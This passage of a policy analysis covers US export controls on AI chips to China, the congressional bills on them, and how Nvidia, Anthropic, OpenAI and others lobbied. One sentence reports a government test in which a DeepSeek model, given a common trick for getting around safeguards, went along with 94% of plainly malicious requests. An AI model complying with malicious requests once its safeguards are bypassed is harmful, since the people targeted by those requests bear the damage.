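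Nvidia mocked these examples within days. A spokesperson said American companies should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that it stood by its submission and that national security was bigger than any one company's interest.

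Both incidents appear in press reports that Anthropic cited in its footnotes. In the 2022 baby bump case, a woman tried to carry more than 200 Intel processors into China. Those were ordinary PC processors, so the case is not evidence of AI chip smuggling. The 2023 lobster case did involve Nvidia graphics chips. Nvidia was wrong to imply that Anthropic had made the stories up, but right that they are poor evidence of how AI servers reach China.

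Another of Anthropic's examples is weaker still. Anthropic described "one major smuggling operation" that sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China through a South Korean company. Those can't have been leading AI chips, because they were worth about $226 each, while an H100 costs about $23,500 by Anthropic's own figures.

The larger cases support Anthropic's main claim. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic cited a fraud case in Singapore involving $390 million of servers. Since then, according to Anthropic, US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers with advanced American chips to China. The charges are unproven, but the amount is more than six times that of the Singapore case.

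Estimates of the total are even larger. Feith cited an estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100s, which would be worth about $15.5 billion at $23,500 each. A shell company in a third country can order whole servers and ship them on, which Nvidia overlooked when it described smugglers struggling with heavy boxes.

The same estimate complicates Amodei's case for controls. In January 2025 he wrote that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but that "it's hard to hide $100B or even $10B". He thought powerful AI would take millions of chips and that well-enforced controls could stop China from getting that many. If 660,000 H100s made up a third of China's compute, as Feith's source suggests, China already had the equivalent of about 2 million. No single lab could train a model on all of those chips, because they are spread over many companies and some are used to serve customers. But Amodei's threshold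 no longer clearly separates a world where only America has powerful AI from one where China has it too.

Anthropic concludes that the government should enforce the controls better. The high price of H200s in China is evidence against the conclusion a critic could equally draw, that the controls don't work. Chinese companies would not pay three times the earlier price if smugglers could bring in as many chips as they wanted.

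### Chips rented abroad and copied models

Chinese labs can also work around the controls without bringing any chips into China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in South-East Asian data centres, on chips they could not legally buy at home. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses much of Anthropic's complaint, though the government has barely begun to enforce it.

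Copying through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, is harder to stop. It is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic says Chinese labs do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI companies. OpenAI and Google have also publicly condemned the practice, so this is one of the few points on which the three labs clearly agree.

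Distillation weakens the case for chip controls if it lets Chinese labs keep up with little compute of their own. Anthropic replies that distillation also needs a minimum amount of compute, so tighter controls would hamper it too. This seems right, but training on copied answers takes far fewer chips than producing the original model. If copying is the main reason Chinese models are so close, Washington would gain more from helping American labs detect fake accounts than from blocking another shipment of H200s.

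It is unclear how much copying American models has helped Chinese labs keep up. In January 2025, Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had done so, and attributed its success to talented engineers and a reported 50,000 Hopper chips. By May 2026, Anthropic treated distillation as one of the main reasons Chinese labs had kept up. Its view may have changed because it found more evidence, most of which outsiders can't see.

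Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he notes that the company had recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it pirated half a million books.

### Would a lead help with bargaining and safety?

Anthropic's paper *2028* describes two possible futures. In one, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead, democracies set the rules for AI, and China has reason to cooperate on safety. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese companies win customers around the world with cheap AI, and the Chinese government uses the technology for repression and cyberattacks.

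Ding calls this a false choice. He accepts that AI surveillance is a real concern, but he thinks Anthropic exaggerates how quickly a better model turns into national power. The paper says a government could deploy new military abilities "in weeks, not years", but Ding's research found that armies and economies took decades to absorb earlier technologies such as electricity. He also thinks China is worse than the United States at spreading new technology, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

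This disagreement affects the value of export controls. If AI changes the balance of power within two years, a temporary lead could be decisive, even if the controls also encourage China to develop its own chips. If the change takes ten years or more, China has time to build that industry, and a short-term lead matters less. Ding points out that Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic now writes of 2028. A delay of a year or so doesn't refute the forecast, especially when models have improved so quickly. Ding's argument about how long armies and companies need to put new models to use is stronger.

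Anthropic offers little evidence that a US lead would make China more willing to negotiate. Beijing's reluctance to let in licensed H200s suggests access to American chips may be a weak bargaining tool. Chinese officials might concede more for Blackwell chips, or for looser limits on chipmaking machines, but nobody has tested this.

Ding warns that tighter controls could damage cooperation on safety. If two governments made an agreement about AI, they might want to check each other's compute through mechanisms built into the chips. China would be less likely to accept this if it saw American chips as a tool for holding it back. Ding says the benefits of controls may still outweigh this risk, but that Anthropic should acknowledge it.

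Others worry that talk of a lead encourages a race. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks his "aggressively adversarial framing" makes good outcomes less likely. If American companies say openly that they want a lasting advantage over China, Chinese leaders have more reason to spend whatever it takes to catch up.

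Anthropic replies that close competition makes a race dangerous. Companies with a rival just behind them feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. The paper adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model went along with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

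These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that American labs would be more careful if China were further behind. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI also compete with one another, and a two-year lead over China doesn't reduce that pressure. To use the lead for safety, the labs would have to slow down together, as some have proposed, or the government would have to make them.

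The theoretical evidence is mixed too. Ding cites a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues. In the version where each team knows only its own ability, adding competitors makes the outcome more dangerous when ability matters little compared with cutting corners, but safer when ability matters a lot.

The two uses of a lead, extending it and allowing time for safety work, are also in tension. Amodei hopes the leading country can use its AI to build better AI and so turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one, which requires American labs to keep moving quickly. If they instead spend 12 months on safety, a 12-month lead is gone unless China slows down as well. A larger lead leaves more time for both, but labs still have to divide that time between the two.

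The argument also depends partly on the leading country being democratic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors he fears might misuse it, because AI could let a government repress people without the cooperation of soldiers or officials. He wants strict limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda. An American lead would therefore bring the benefits he expects only if the United States also adopted and kept such limits.

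### Do the controls mainly help the labs?

Nvidia's accusation that Anthropic wants to win through regulation has some basis. Chinese labs sell cheap models and give others away, which would be harder with fewer chips. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in the filing for its share sale that rivals in less regulated countries could develop and grow faster. Export controls would slow some of those rivals.

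Controls could also leave more chips for American buyers. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic wrote that short supply was limiting American labs' compute, and that the world could not build enough AI infrastructure both in the United States and overseas in the near term. It supported caps on foreign compute partly because they would keep data centre construction in America and under the control of American companies. Anthropic presented this as a national security issue, but it is also one of the companies that would use those data centres.

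OpenAI has used competition with China to support an even wider range of requests. In the same submission that called for chip controls, Lehane asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state safety laws and to protect their right to train on copyrighted work. He wrote that without that right "the race for AI is effectively over", because Chinese developers would use the data anyway. Both changes would save OpenAI money whether or not they slowed China's progress.

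Amodei denies that the controls are a way to avoid competition, and says that American companies still have to build better models to win. He also says that people in China should benefit from AI in areas such as medicine, and that the aim is to prevent military dominance. In practice, it is difficult to separate medical from military uses, because the same chips can run a hospital's AI system and a military one.

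Anthropic has also asked for rules that would bind it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block their release. In January 2026 he named AI companies among the possible threats to freedom, and admitted this was awkward for the head of one to say. A company that cared only about profit would be less likely to ask for such rules, although large labs can afford testing more easily than small ones.

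Ding is also concerned that many people with the expertise to criticize Anthropic's paper now work for the company or hope to. He says its employees include former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy. If he is right, a lack of published criticism is weak evidence that experts agree with the paper.

The labs have a commercial motive, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic campaigns so much harder than the others, since OpenAI, Meta and xAI compete with the same Chinese companies and need the same chips. Sincere belief could explain the difference. So could Anthropic's choice of suppliers. Amazon, one of its main backers, makes its own AI chips, so Anthropic may have less to fear from angering Nvidia.

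## How did the firms line up on the bills before Congress?

The companies have not split neatly into chipmakers against labs on individual bills. In 2025, Microsoft and Amazon joined Anthropic in backing the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones, while Nvidia opposed it. As of 2026, Anthropic is the only large AI company known to support all three chip bills before Congress. The trade association ITI, whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, has tried to stop them.

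### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025, senators added the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act to their version of the defence bill. It would have required chipmakers to deal with unmet American demand before exporting advanced chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) described the procedure in a letter to congressional leaders that September. A company applying for an export licence would have to certify that nobody in the United States wanted the chips and that the sale would not disrupt supply. Without that certification, BIS would apply a presumption of denial. Chipmakers would also have to fill outstanding American orders and could not offer foreign buyers better prices, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*.

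If Nvidia wanted to ship 1,000 chips to Tencent while a startup in Ohio was waiting for 50 of the same kind, it would have to supply the startup first. If another American company then ordered 200, Nvidia would have to fill that order too before exporting any. The rule would work almost like a ban during a shortage but have little effect once American buyers had all the chips they wanted.

The bill's effect on the H20 was less clear. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and probably few American companies wanted it, so Nvidia might have been able to certify that it had no American customers waiting. But the H20 uses memory and packaging that could go into better chips, so BIS could have decided that producing the H20 disrupted supply to American customers.

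The Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass the defence bill with GAIN AI in it. The vote is weak evidence of support for GAIN AI itself, because senators were voting on the whole package. The House version had no similar clause, as Mondaq noted, and negotiators left GAIN AI out of the final law.

### Why the chipmakers fought GAIN AI

The chip association objected mainly that no company could honestly sign the certificate. Chips take a long time to produce and many are made to order, so a chipmaker nearly always has unfilled orders that officials might count as a backlog. Any American buyer could hold up an export indefinitely just by expressing interest. It also objected that applicants would have to publish confidential information about their prices and customers.

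It also warned that the law would reach far beyond China, adding licence requirements for more than 140 countries and covering chips such as those in gaming consoles. Khawam and Reuters' *Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls* (2025) describe a narrower bill that put American buyers ahead of those in China and other "countries of concern". The difference may come from changes to the text after September. The scope matters a great deal for Nvidia, which earns much more from the rest of the world than from China.

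ITI (2025) wrote to the same leaders three days after the chip association, arguing that GAIN AI would overload BIS and put burdens on American chipmakers that their Chinese competitors would escape. It preferred better enforcement of the existing rules and supported a $122 million increase in BIS's budget. Anthropic, on the other side of the debate, had also asked for more enforcement money.

The chip association said American buyers would get enough chips without the law. Nvidia later told investors that supply was a constraint, which counts against this claim. But Chinese buyers were not necessarily causing any US shortage. Nvidia sold few H20s to China that autumn, so giving American buyers priority would have freed very few chips. The rule would have mattered more in 2026, once BIS was approving exports on a much larger scale.

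Nvidia opposed the bill even though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted the principle behind it. In December 2025 he told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*. He took the same position a year later in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, writing that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

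Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored GAIN AI, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had lobbied him to abandon his bill "and now you're saying you're for it", Faisal reported. Huang's principle is compatible with the bill but lets Nvidia decide who gets chips first, whereas the bill would have required the company to prove to BIS that no American buyer was waiting.

### Why Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic backed it

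In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had publicly endorsed GAIN AI and that officials at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that they supported it too. Anthropic also supported the bill.

The bill would have let American cloud companies buy Nvidia's chips before Chinese rivals such as Alibaba. Anthropic, a customer of the American companies, would have benefited indirectly, while the Chinese labs it competes with would have had to wait.

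GAIN AI would also have exempted trusted American cloud operators from licence requirements when they shipped chips to their own data centres in most foreign countries. The bill would therefore have made some of Microsoft's exports easier while restricting Nvidia's. The exemption was probably a large part of the bill's appeal to cloud companies, although neither Microsoft nor Amazon has said how much it mattered.

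Google and Meta could have gained in the same ways, but neither is known to have taken a position. Google designs its own AI chips, so priority for Nvidia's chips is less valuable to it. Meta's silence is harder to explain, though it may not have wanted to anger Nvidia, its main supplier.

Microsoft and Amazon both belong to ITI, which was lobbying against the GAIN AI Act. ITI noted in a footnote to its letter that it was giving the members' collective opinion and "not the position of any one company", and not all of its members opposed the bill.

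### AI OVERWATCH: a ban and a waiting period

Of the three 2026 bills, the first, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would affect Nvidia most directly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, wrote the bill, and Banks leads the Senate version with support from the Democrat Elizabeth Warren.

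The bill divides advanced chips into two groups. BIS would have to refuse every licence to send the most powerful ones, such as top Blackwell chips, to China and other countries of concern. For weaker chips such as the H200, BIS would have to notify Congress 30 days before granting a licence, during which Congress could pass a resolution blocking the sale.

The committee's version also tried to stop chipmakers from responding to a new threshold by designing a slightly weaker chip, as Nvidia did with the H20. Companies could keep applying to sell the H200, but BIS would have to refuse licences for any chip with similar processing power that first went on sale after January 1, 2026.

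According to Faisal, the Blackwell ban would last at least 18 months in the version that lawmakers were preparing to attach to the defence bill in December. Curi reported that sponsors had cut this from two years and that ITI still called 18 months "an eternity". She described the 18 months as the time Congress would have to review licences, but the review period seems to be a separate 30 days.

If the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026 and the ban takes effect then, the shorter ban could expire in mid-2028, about seven months before Trump's term ends. A two-year ban would have lasted nearly until the end of his term.

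The administration already blocks Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would change nothing at first. Supporters want it because Trump could not lift it in a trade deal, as he did the restrictions on the H20 and H200. American Compass, a conservative economic think tank that supports the bill, describes this part of the bill as writing existing restrictions into law.

The review of H200 licences is probably a weaker restriction than it sounds. Lawmakers copied it from the law on arms sales. Khawam notes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block sales under that law since the 1970s, but have never ultimately stopped one. The president can veto any such resolution.

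Congress has had more influence over arms sales through informal talks, because the State Department usually waits if a senior committee member objects. The Commerce Department could do the same for chips, but the 30-day rule wouldn't require it to. Even so, the review would delay and publicize sales that Beijing already makes unpredictable.

American Compass says the bill would also require that sales of these weaker chips not help an adversary's military or reduce American supply and computing capacity. The condition on American supply and computing capacity revives part of GAIN AI.

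Two provisions in the January version would have affected companies immediately. One would cancel all existing licences for the covered chips, which could stop Nvidia from shipping H200s that had already been approved. The other would freeze new licences until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy for keeping the US lead over China. It is unclear whether the December version keeps either provision.

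The bill would help cloud companies in some ways and restrict them in others. The January version included an exemption much like GAIN AI's. Under it, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle could send chips to data centres outside the restricted countries without some of the usual licences, provided they kept ownership and control of the chips and met security standards. But the December version also restricts remote use of advanced chips by Chinese AI companies. A cloud company would find it easier to open a data centre in Malaysia, for example, but harder to rent the chips there to ByteDance.

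In 2025, ITI objected that an earlier remote-access bill could make American companies less competitive, though it thought a version by Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden was an improvement. McCormick backs the language now in AI OVERWATCH.

### Chip Security: finding out where chips go

The Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026. In its latest form, the bill would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Republican Senator Tom Cotton's version would also require exporters to report chips that buyers had diverted or tampered with, according to Roll Call.

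A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply, so the chip doesn't need a satellite receiver. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. A server in Singapore could use this to confirm that a chip was still near Singapore and not in Beijing, but not to identify who was using it.

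The bill leaves much of the technical detail to the Commerce Department. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would make the department consult experts in areas such as firmware and privacy, and report to Congress within 210 days of the law taking effect. This partly meets ITI's 2025 request for a study of location checks. But ITI wanted the study instead of a requirement, and the amendment still assumes there will be a requirement.

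ITI's main argument against tracking is commercial. It wrote in 2025 that if American chips report their location, Chinese companies can advertise theirs as tracking-free, and some foreign buyers will prefer those. The concern has some basis, since Beijing cited security worries when it discouraged companies from buying the H20, though Khawam doubts these were its main reason. But Huawei is in a poor position to take many foreign customers while it cannot supply all its Chinese ones.

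Perlo (2026) reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that six firms tracking international shipments of sensitive technology wrote in support of the bill. They said it would make American chipmakers more competitive, the opposite of ITI's claim. Companies like these would profit from the bill because they could sell the tracking, so their letter is no better as evidence than Nvidia's opposition.

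Nvidia has moved closer to the bill in practice. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reports that a former congressional staff member who dealt with the company for several months called it the biggest opponent of Chip Security and AI OVERWATCH. Until US prosecutors brought smuggling charges in 2025, Nvidia and Huang had argued that its chips were not being smuggled into China. In December 2026, Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into the country, and wrote that no company could stop them alone.

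That week Nvidia also said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that tracking is unworkable or that foreign buyers will never accept it, though it could still object to the government designing the system.

Political pressure may explain some of the change. In November, senators pushed harder for the bills.

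### MATCH: the machines that make chips

Under the MATCH Act, the Commerce and State Departments would press allies to copy American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Allies would have 150 days before US export rules applied to their companies' machines.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved this bill with bipartisan support. In the Senate, Republican Pete Ricketts introduced it with Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and two other senators.

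The rules on servicing could matter as much as the rules on new sales, because chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. An earlier version of the bill would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators softened the ban so that companies such as ASML could service them with American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, more than twice the share Nvidia got from China in its latest reported quarters.

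Nvidia has less reason to fight MATCH than any of the other bills, because it would slow Huawei's manufacturing without reducing Nvidia's own sales. The former staff member quoted by The Straits Times did not name MATCH among the bills Nvidia opposed most strongly. ITI opposes it anyway, which suggests that the association is acting for its members across the industry and not for Nvidia alone.

### ITI's letter and Anthropic's resignation

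On September 3, 2026, ITI and other business groups asked Congress to drop all three bills from the defence bill. They argued that AI OVERWATCH would weaken American companies in world markets, that Chip Security would make foreign buyers distrust American products, and that MATCH would damage relations with allies.

Anthropic told ITI that it was leaving the association. When Curi reported this five days later, an ITI spokesperson said the association's position reflected a "broad consensus" and that "our membership is aligned". Anthropic's departure shows that one member disagreed strongly, but not how many others agreed with the letter.

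That uncertainty matters most for OpenAI. In 2025 it asked for strict chip controls on China, close to what AI OVERWATCH would impose, yet by September 2026 it belonged to an association lobbying to block the bill. OpenAI may have changed its mind, it may support controls but dislike the ones in this bill, or it may value membership enough to tolerate a letter it would not have written. It has not publicly explained which.

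Google's own view of the three bills is also unclear. As a cloud company, it could gain from the licence exemption and lose from the limits on remote access, so its membership of ITI doesn't show where it stands. The same is true of Microsoft and Amazon. Both supported GAIN AI in 2025, but that doesn't mean they support the 2026 bills.

Nvidia's opposition, by contrast, is documented outside the ITI letter. Huang publicly opposed AI OVERWATCH in January, months before ITI wrote. AMD's position is less certain. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that AMD joined Nvidia in asking the White House to remove or soften the provisions. That would fit AMD's interests, but the claim comes from a small news site and needs better evidence.

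### Allies outside the industry

Much of the organized support for the bills comes from conservative groups. In August 2026, American Compass, Heritage Action (the lobbying arm of the Heritage Foundation) and the Foundation for American Innovation (a right-leaning technology think tank) urged House Republican leaders to put all three bills in the final defence bill, Semafor reported. The groups argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* that computing power was critical to intelligence work, cyber-warfare and weapons, and that the United States should not trade away its advantage.

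FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the hawkish think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, had organized a broader coalition letter in June. FDD Action (2026) asked Congress for five measures, including AI OVERWATCH and limits on China's remote access to American compute. Its list of ways China was catching up, including smuggling, rented chips and distillation, closely matches Anthropic's.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington non-profit, also supports the bills. It welcomed their inclusion in the Senate package in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* (Rocco). Support from groups like these suggests that the bills are more than an Anthropic project, since most of the groups sell no AI models and would gain no customers if Chinese labs fell behind.

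The White House sided with the bills' opponents for much of the year. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, endorsed a description of AI OVERWATCH as an attack on the president's authority. Semafor reported in August that the administration opposed all three bills, although White House officials had given technical help with the text in the Senate package. That help is weak evidence that the administration had changed its mind, because officials often help draft bills they oppose to limit the damage if they pass. In November, a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation still called winning White House support the main hurdle.

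Besides the Dutch government, China's has objected, saying that such measures would disrupt global supply chains.

### What predicts a company's side

In the table, "ITI only" means that the association opposed the bill and the company's own position is not known.

| Company | GAIN AI (2025) | AI OVERWATCH (2026) | Chip Security (2026) | MATCH (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against | Against | Against, but now uses its own tracking | ITI only |
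| AMD | ITI only | ITI; one weak report of direct lobbying | ITI only | ITI only |
| Microsoft | For | ITI only | ITI only | ITI only |
| Amazon | For, in private | ITI only | ITI only | ITI only |
| Google | ITI only | ITI only | ITI only | ITI only |
| OpenAI | None known | ITI only | ITI only | ITI only |
| Anthropic | For | For | For | For |
| Meta | ITI only | ITI only | ITI only | ITI only |
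| xAI | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| ASML | None known | None known | None known | Dutch government objects on its behalf |

The best predictor of whether a company opposed a bill is whether it stood to lose customers. Nvidia fought hardest against the bills that threatened its own exports, and the Dutch government intervened over the one that threatened ASML's. Whether a company makes chips or AI models is a less reliable predictor. Amazon designs AI chips, but it supported GAIN AI because the bill affected it mainly as a buyer of chips.

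Potential gains predict support much less well. OpenAI, Meta and xAI all compete with Chinese labs and need scarce chips, yet none is known to have publicly backed any of the four bills. A company that would gain only a little from a bill can leave the campaigning to others, especially if it depends on Nvidia for chips. Anthropic could have done the same, but instead it left a major trade association.

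Microsoft's record fits the customer explanation best. It opposed the Biden administration's caps, which would have limited its data centres abroad. It backed GAIN AI, which would have restricted Nvidia's exports and eased Microsoft's own through an exemption. It is not known to have endorsed AI OVERWATCH, which has a similar exemption but could also cause it to lose Chinese customers who rent chips abroad.

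## What did the lobbying cost, and did it decide the outcome?

Nvidia spent $4.97 million on federal lobbying in 2025, less than six minutes of revenue at its latest quarterly pace. It got most of what it wanted that year. The Trump administration agreed to sales of the H20 and then the H200 to China, and Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia did worse in 2026. Three new chip bills advanced in Congress, and by midyear Anthropic was spending more on lobbying than Nvidia.

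Such small sums probably didn't decide much on their own. Huang's personal access to Trump may have mattered more, but Trump also had his own reasons to allow the sales. Even when Nvidia won in Washington, the Chinese government kept out most of the chips.

### What the companies reported

US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying every quarter. They list the subjects they lobbied on but give one total for all of them, so it is impossible to say how much Nvidia spent on lobbying about China. In early 2024 Nvidia paid two outside firms $80,000 each for work on subjects that included wireless communications and subsidies for American chip factories, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. At that rate, the two firms would have received $640,000 over a full year. In the first quarter of 2025 alone, Nvidia spent nearly $1 million on lobbying.

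The table below lists Nvidia's lobbying spending alongside the main decisions on chip sales. The 2025 total comes from *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026), and the figure for the first half of that year comes from Legis1. The amounts for the second and fourth quarters of 2025 were calculated by subtracting published figures.

| Quarter | Nvidia's lobbying | Main events |
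|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2024 | $0.16 million | H20 on sale in China |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | Nearly $1.0 million | Anthropic and OpenAI call for strict controls on China |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | Over $0.7 million | Washington stops H20 sales |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | $1.9 million | Washington agrees to license the H20; chipmakers fight GAIN |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | About $1.3 million | Congress drops GAIN; Trump agrees to H200 sales |
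| Apr–Jun 2026 | $1.25 million | BIS has approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China |

Nvidia spent the most on lobbying in the quarter that began in July 2025. It had won the H20 decision by mid-July, so most of that quarter's lobbying came afterwards. Much of it was probably aimed at GAIN, although Legis1 also links the spending to antitrust, energy for data centres and general rules on AI.

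The labs started later and caught up quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1.2 million. Anthropic's spending had more than doubled in a year, and OpenAI's had nearly doubled. But the two companies said they were lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence contracts, and both were preparing to go public. Anthropic's total, like Nvidia's, is therefore a poor measure of what it spent lobbying on chip controls, which Anthropic supports and Nvidia opposes.

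Larger technology companies spend much more. Meta spent $5.99 million in the same quarter. Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Tesla and Google's parent, Alphabet, together spent about $14 million, an average of $2.8 million each, so Microsoft may well have outspent both Nvidia and Anthropic. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) spent $1.8 million in all of 2025, a record for the group.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives a higher count. It puts combined lobbying spending by Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while the CNBC figures add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have counted some money twice by adding the reports of outside lobbying firms to those of the companies that hired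 them, but its figures are still useful for the trend. The three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026. That count excludes AMD and Microsoft.

### Nvidia's $5 million and CBS's $10.5 million

News reports and politicians have given at least three figures for the lobbying on chip sales, including $3.5 million for Nvidia in 2025 and the $5 million that Senator Jim Banks has cited. The $3.5 million probably covers only January to September, because the first three quarters add up to about $3.6 million. The $5 million matches Nvidia's total for the full year.

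The third and largest figure, nearly $10.5 million, comes from CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, published on December 1, 2026. CBS said the lobbying was meant to preserve the industry's sales to China and that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped run it. Teter has long sat on the SIA's board and helped direct its lobbying.

The $10.5 million can't be what the SIA spent in 2025, because its record rate is $1.8 million a year. Adding Nvidia's own 2025 lobbying brings the total to about $6.8 million, and Pritchard could not find the source of the remaining $3.7 million in the filings. CBS may have included part of 2026, since Nvidia would spend about $3.75 million in three quarters at its mid-2026 rate. That is a guess, and it would leave out whatever the SIA spent in 2026.

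The $10.5 million may not all have been spent on lobbying about China, since the SIA also lobbies on research funding and supply chains. The safest figures are therefore the separate 2025 totals of $4.97 million for Nvidia and $1.8 million for the SIA, which cover every subject each lobbied on.

Even the highest figure is small compared with the sales at stake. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 came to $2.4 billion, almost 500 times its lobbying bill for 2025. If half of that was left after costs and Washington's 25% charge, the lobbying would have paid for itself even if it raised the chance of approval by only half a percentage point. Nvidia's decision to spend the money is therefore almost no evidence that the lobbying worked.

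### Huang's dinners, Teter's calls and the "doomers"

Nvidia expanded its lobbying staff from 4 people in 2022 to 34, according to *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), a summary of the CBS report. But its most valuable lobbyist was its chief executive, Huang, who attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club in April 2025 and met Trump and Republican senators on the same day that December. Senator Elizabeth Warren also cited a trip to meet President Xi Jinping and a private dinner with Senate Republicans in 2026, in a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee. Lobbying totals exclude campaign donations and the price of dinners like the one at Mar-a-Lago.

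Huang was less willing to appear in public. He declined to testify at a Senate hearing on AI on June 11, 2026, and Warren replied that the American people deserved answers "in a public forum", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026). Warren is the committee's senior Democrat and a sponsor of AI OVERWATCH, so she had her own reasons to publicize his decision.

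Teter tried to influence the officials who write and apply the rules. Sources told CBS that he spoke to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. Former officials and colleagues called Teter a "bulldog" who "steamrolled" policymakers, and a former SIA official said he had co-opted the association to lobby against stricter controls. The SIA honoured Lutnick at an event in March.

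These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, some of whom may have lost arguments to Teter. Nvidia's policy on political activity says that sitting on an association's board does not mean the company agrees with the association's positions, but the complaint about the SIA is that it took its positions from Nvidia. If that is true, the SIA's letter against GAIN may be better evidence of Nvidia's views than of its other members' views.

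Nvidia also portrayed GAIN as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers", people who believe AI could destroy humanity, while Congress debated the bill in 2025, according to a New York Times report summarized by TheFly. Although the bill's sponsor, Banks, is a conservative Republican, this description may have helped Nvidia with an administration that disliked AI regulation, because it tied a trade rule to a cause the White House already opposed. The charge was harder to make by 2026, when Heritage Action and other conservative groups were campaigning for the new bills.

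### The H20 ban and its reversal

The first test of Huang's access came in April 2025. After the Mar-a-Lago dinner, the White House reportedly paused its plans to restrict the H20, which surprised people in the chip industry who had expected tighter controls. The pause lasted about a week. On April 15, Nvidia announced it would take a charge of about $5.5 billion because of new limits on the chip (Fortune, 2025). The actual charge was $4.5 billion.

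The dinner gained Nvidia a few days at most. The White House may never have paused anything and may simply have still been deciding. Either way, Nvidia lost, even though it had just spent more on lobbying than in any earlier quarter and its chief executive had been a guest at the president's club.

Three months later, in July 2025, the administration changed its mind. Nvidia said it was applying to resume H20 sales and that the government had assured it that licences would be granted. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected in a letter to Lutnick on July 18.

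Huang's lobbying may explain the reversal, but other companies also benefited from a change of policy that month. According to S&P Global, the Commerce Department lifted its licence requirement for chip design software on July 2, less than two months after imposing it. Nvidia doesn't sell that software, so its lobbying probably doesn't explain that decision. A better explanation is that the administration was relaxing several controls as part of its dealings with Beijing, and the H20 restriction may have been one of them.

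### GAIN and the H200 in December 2025

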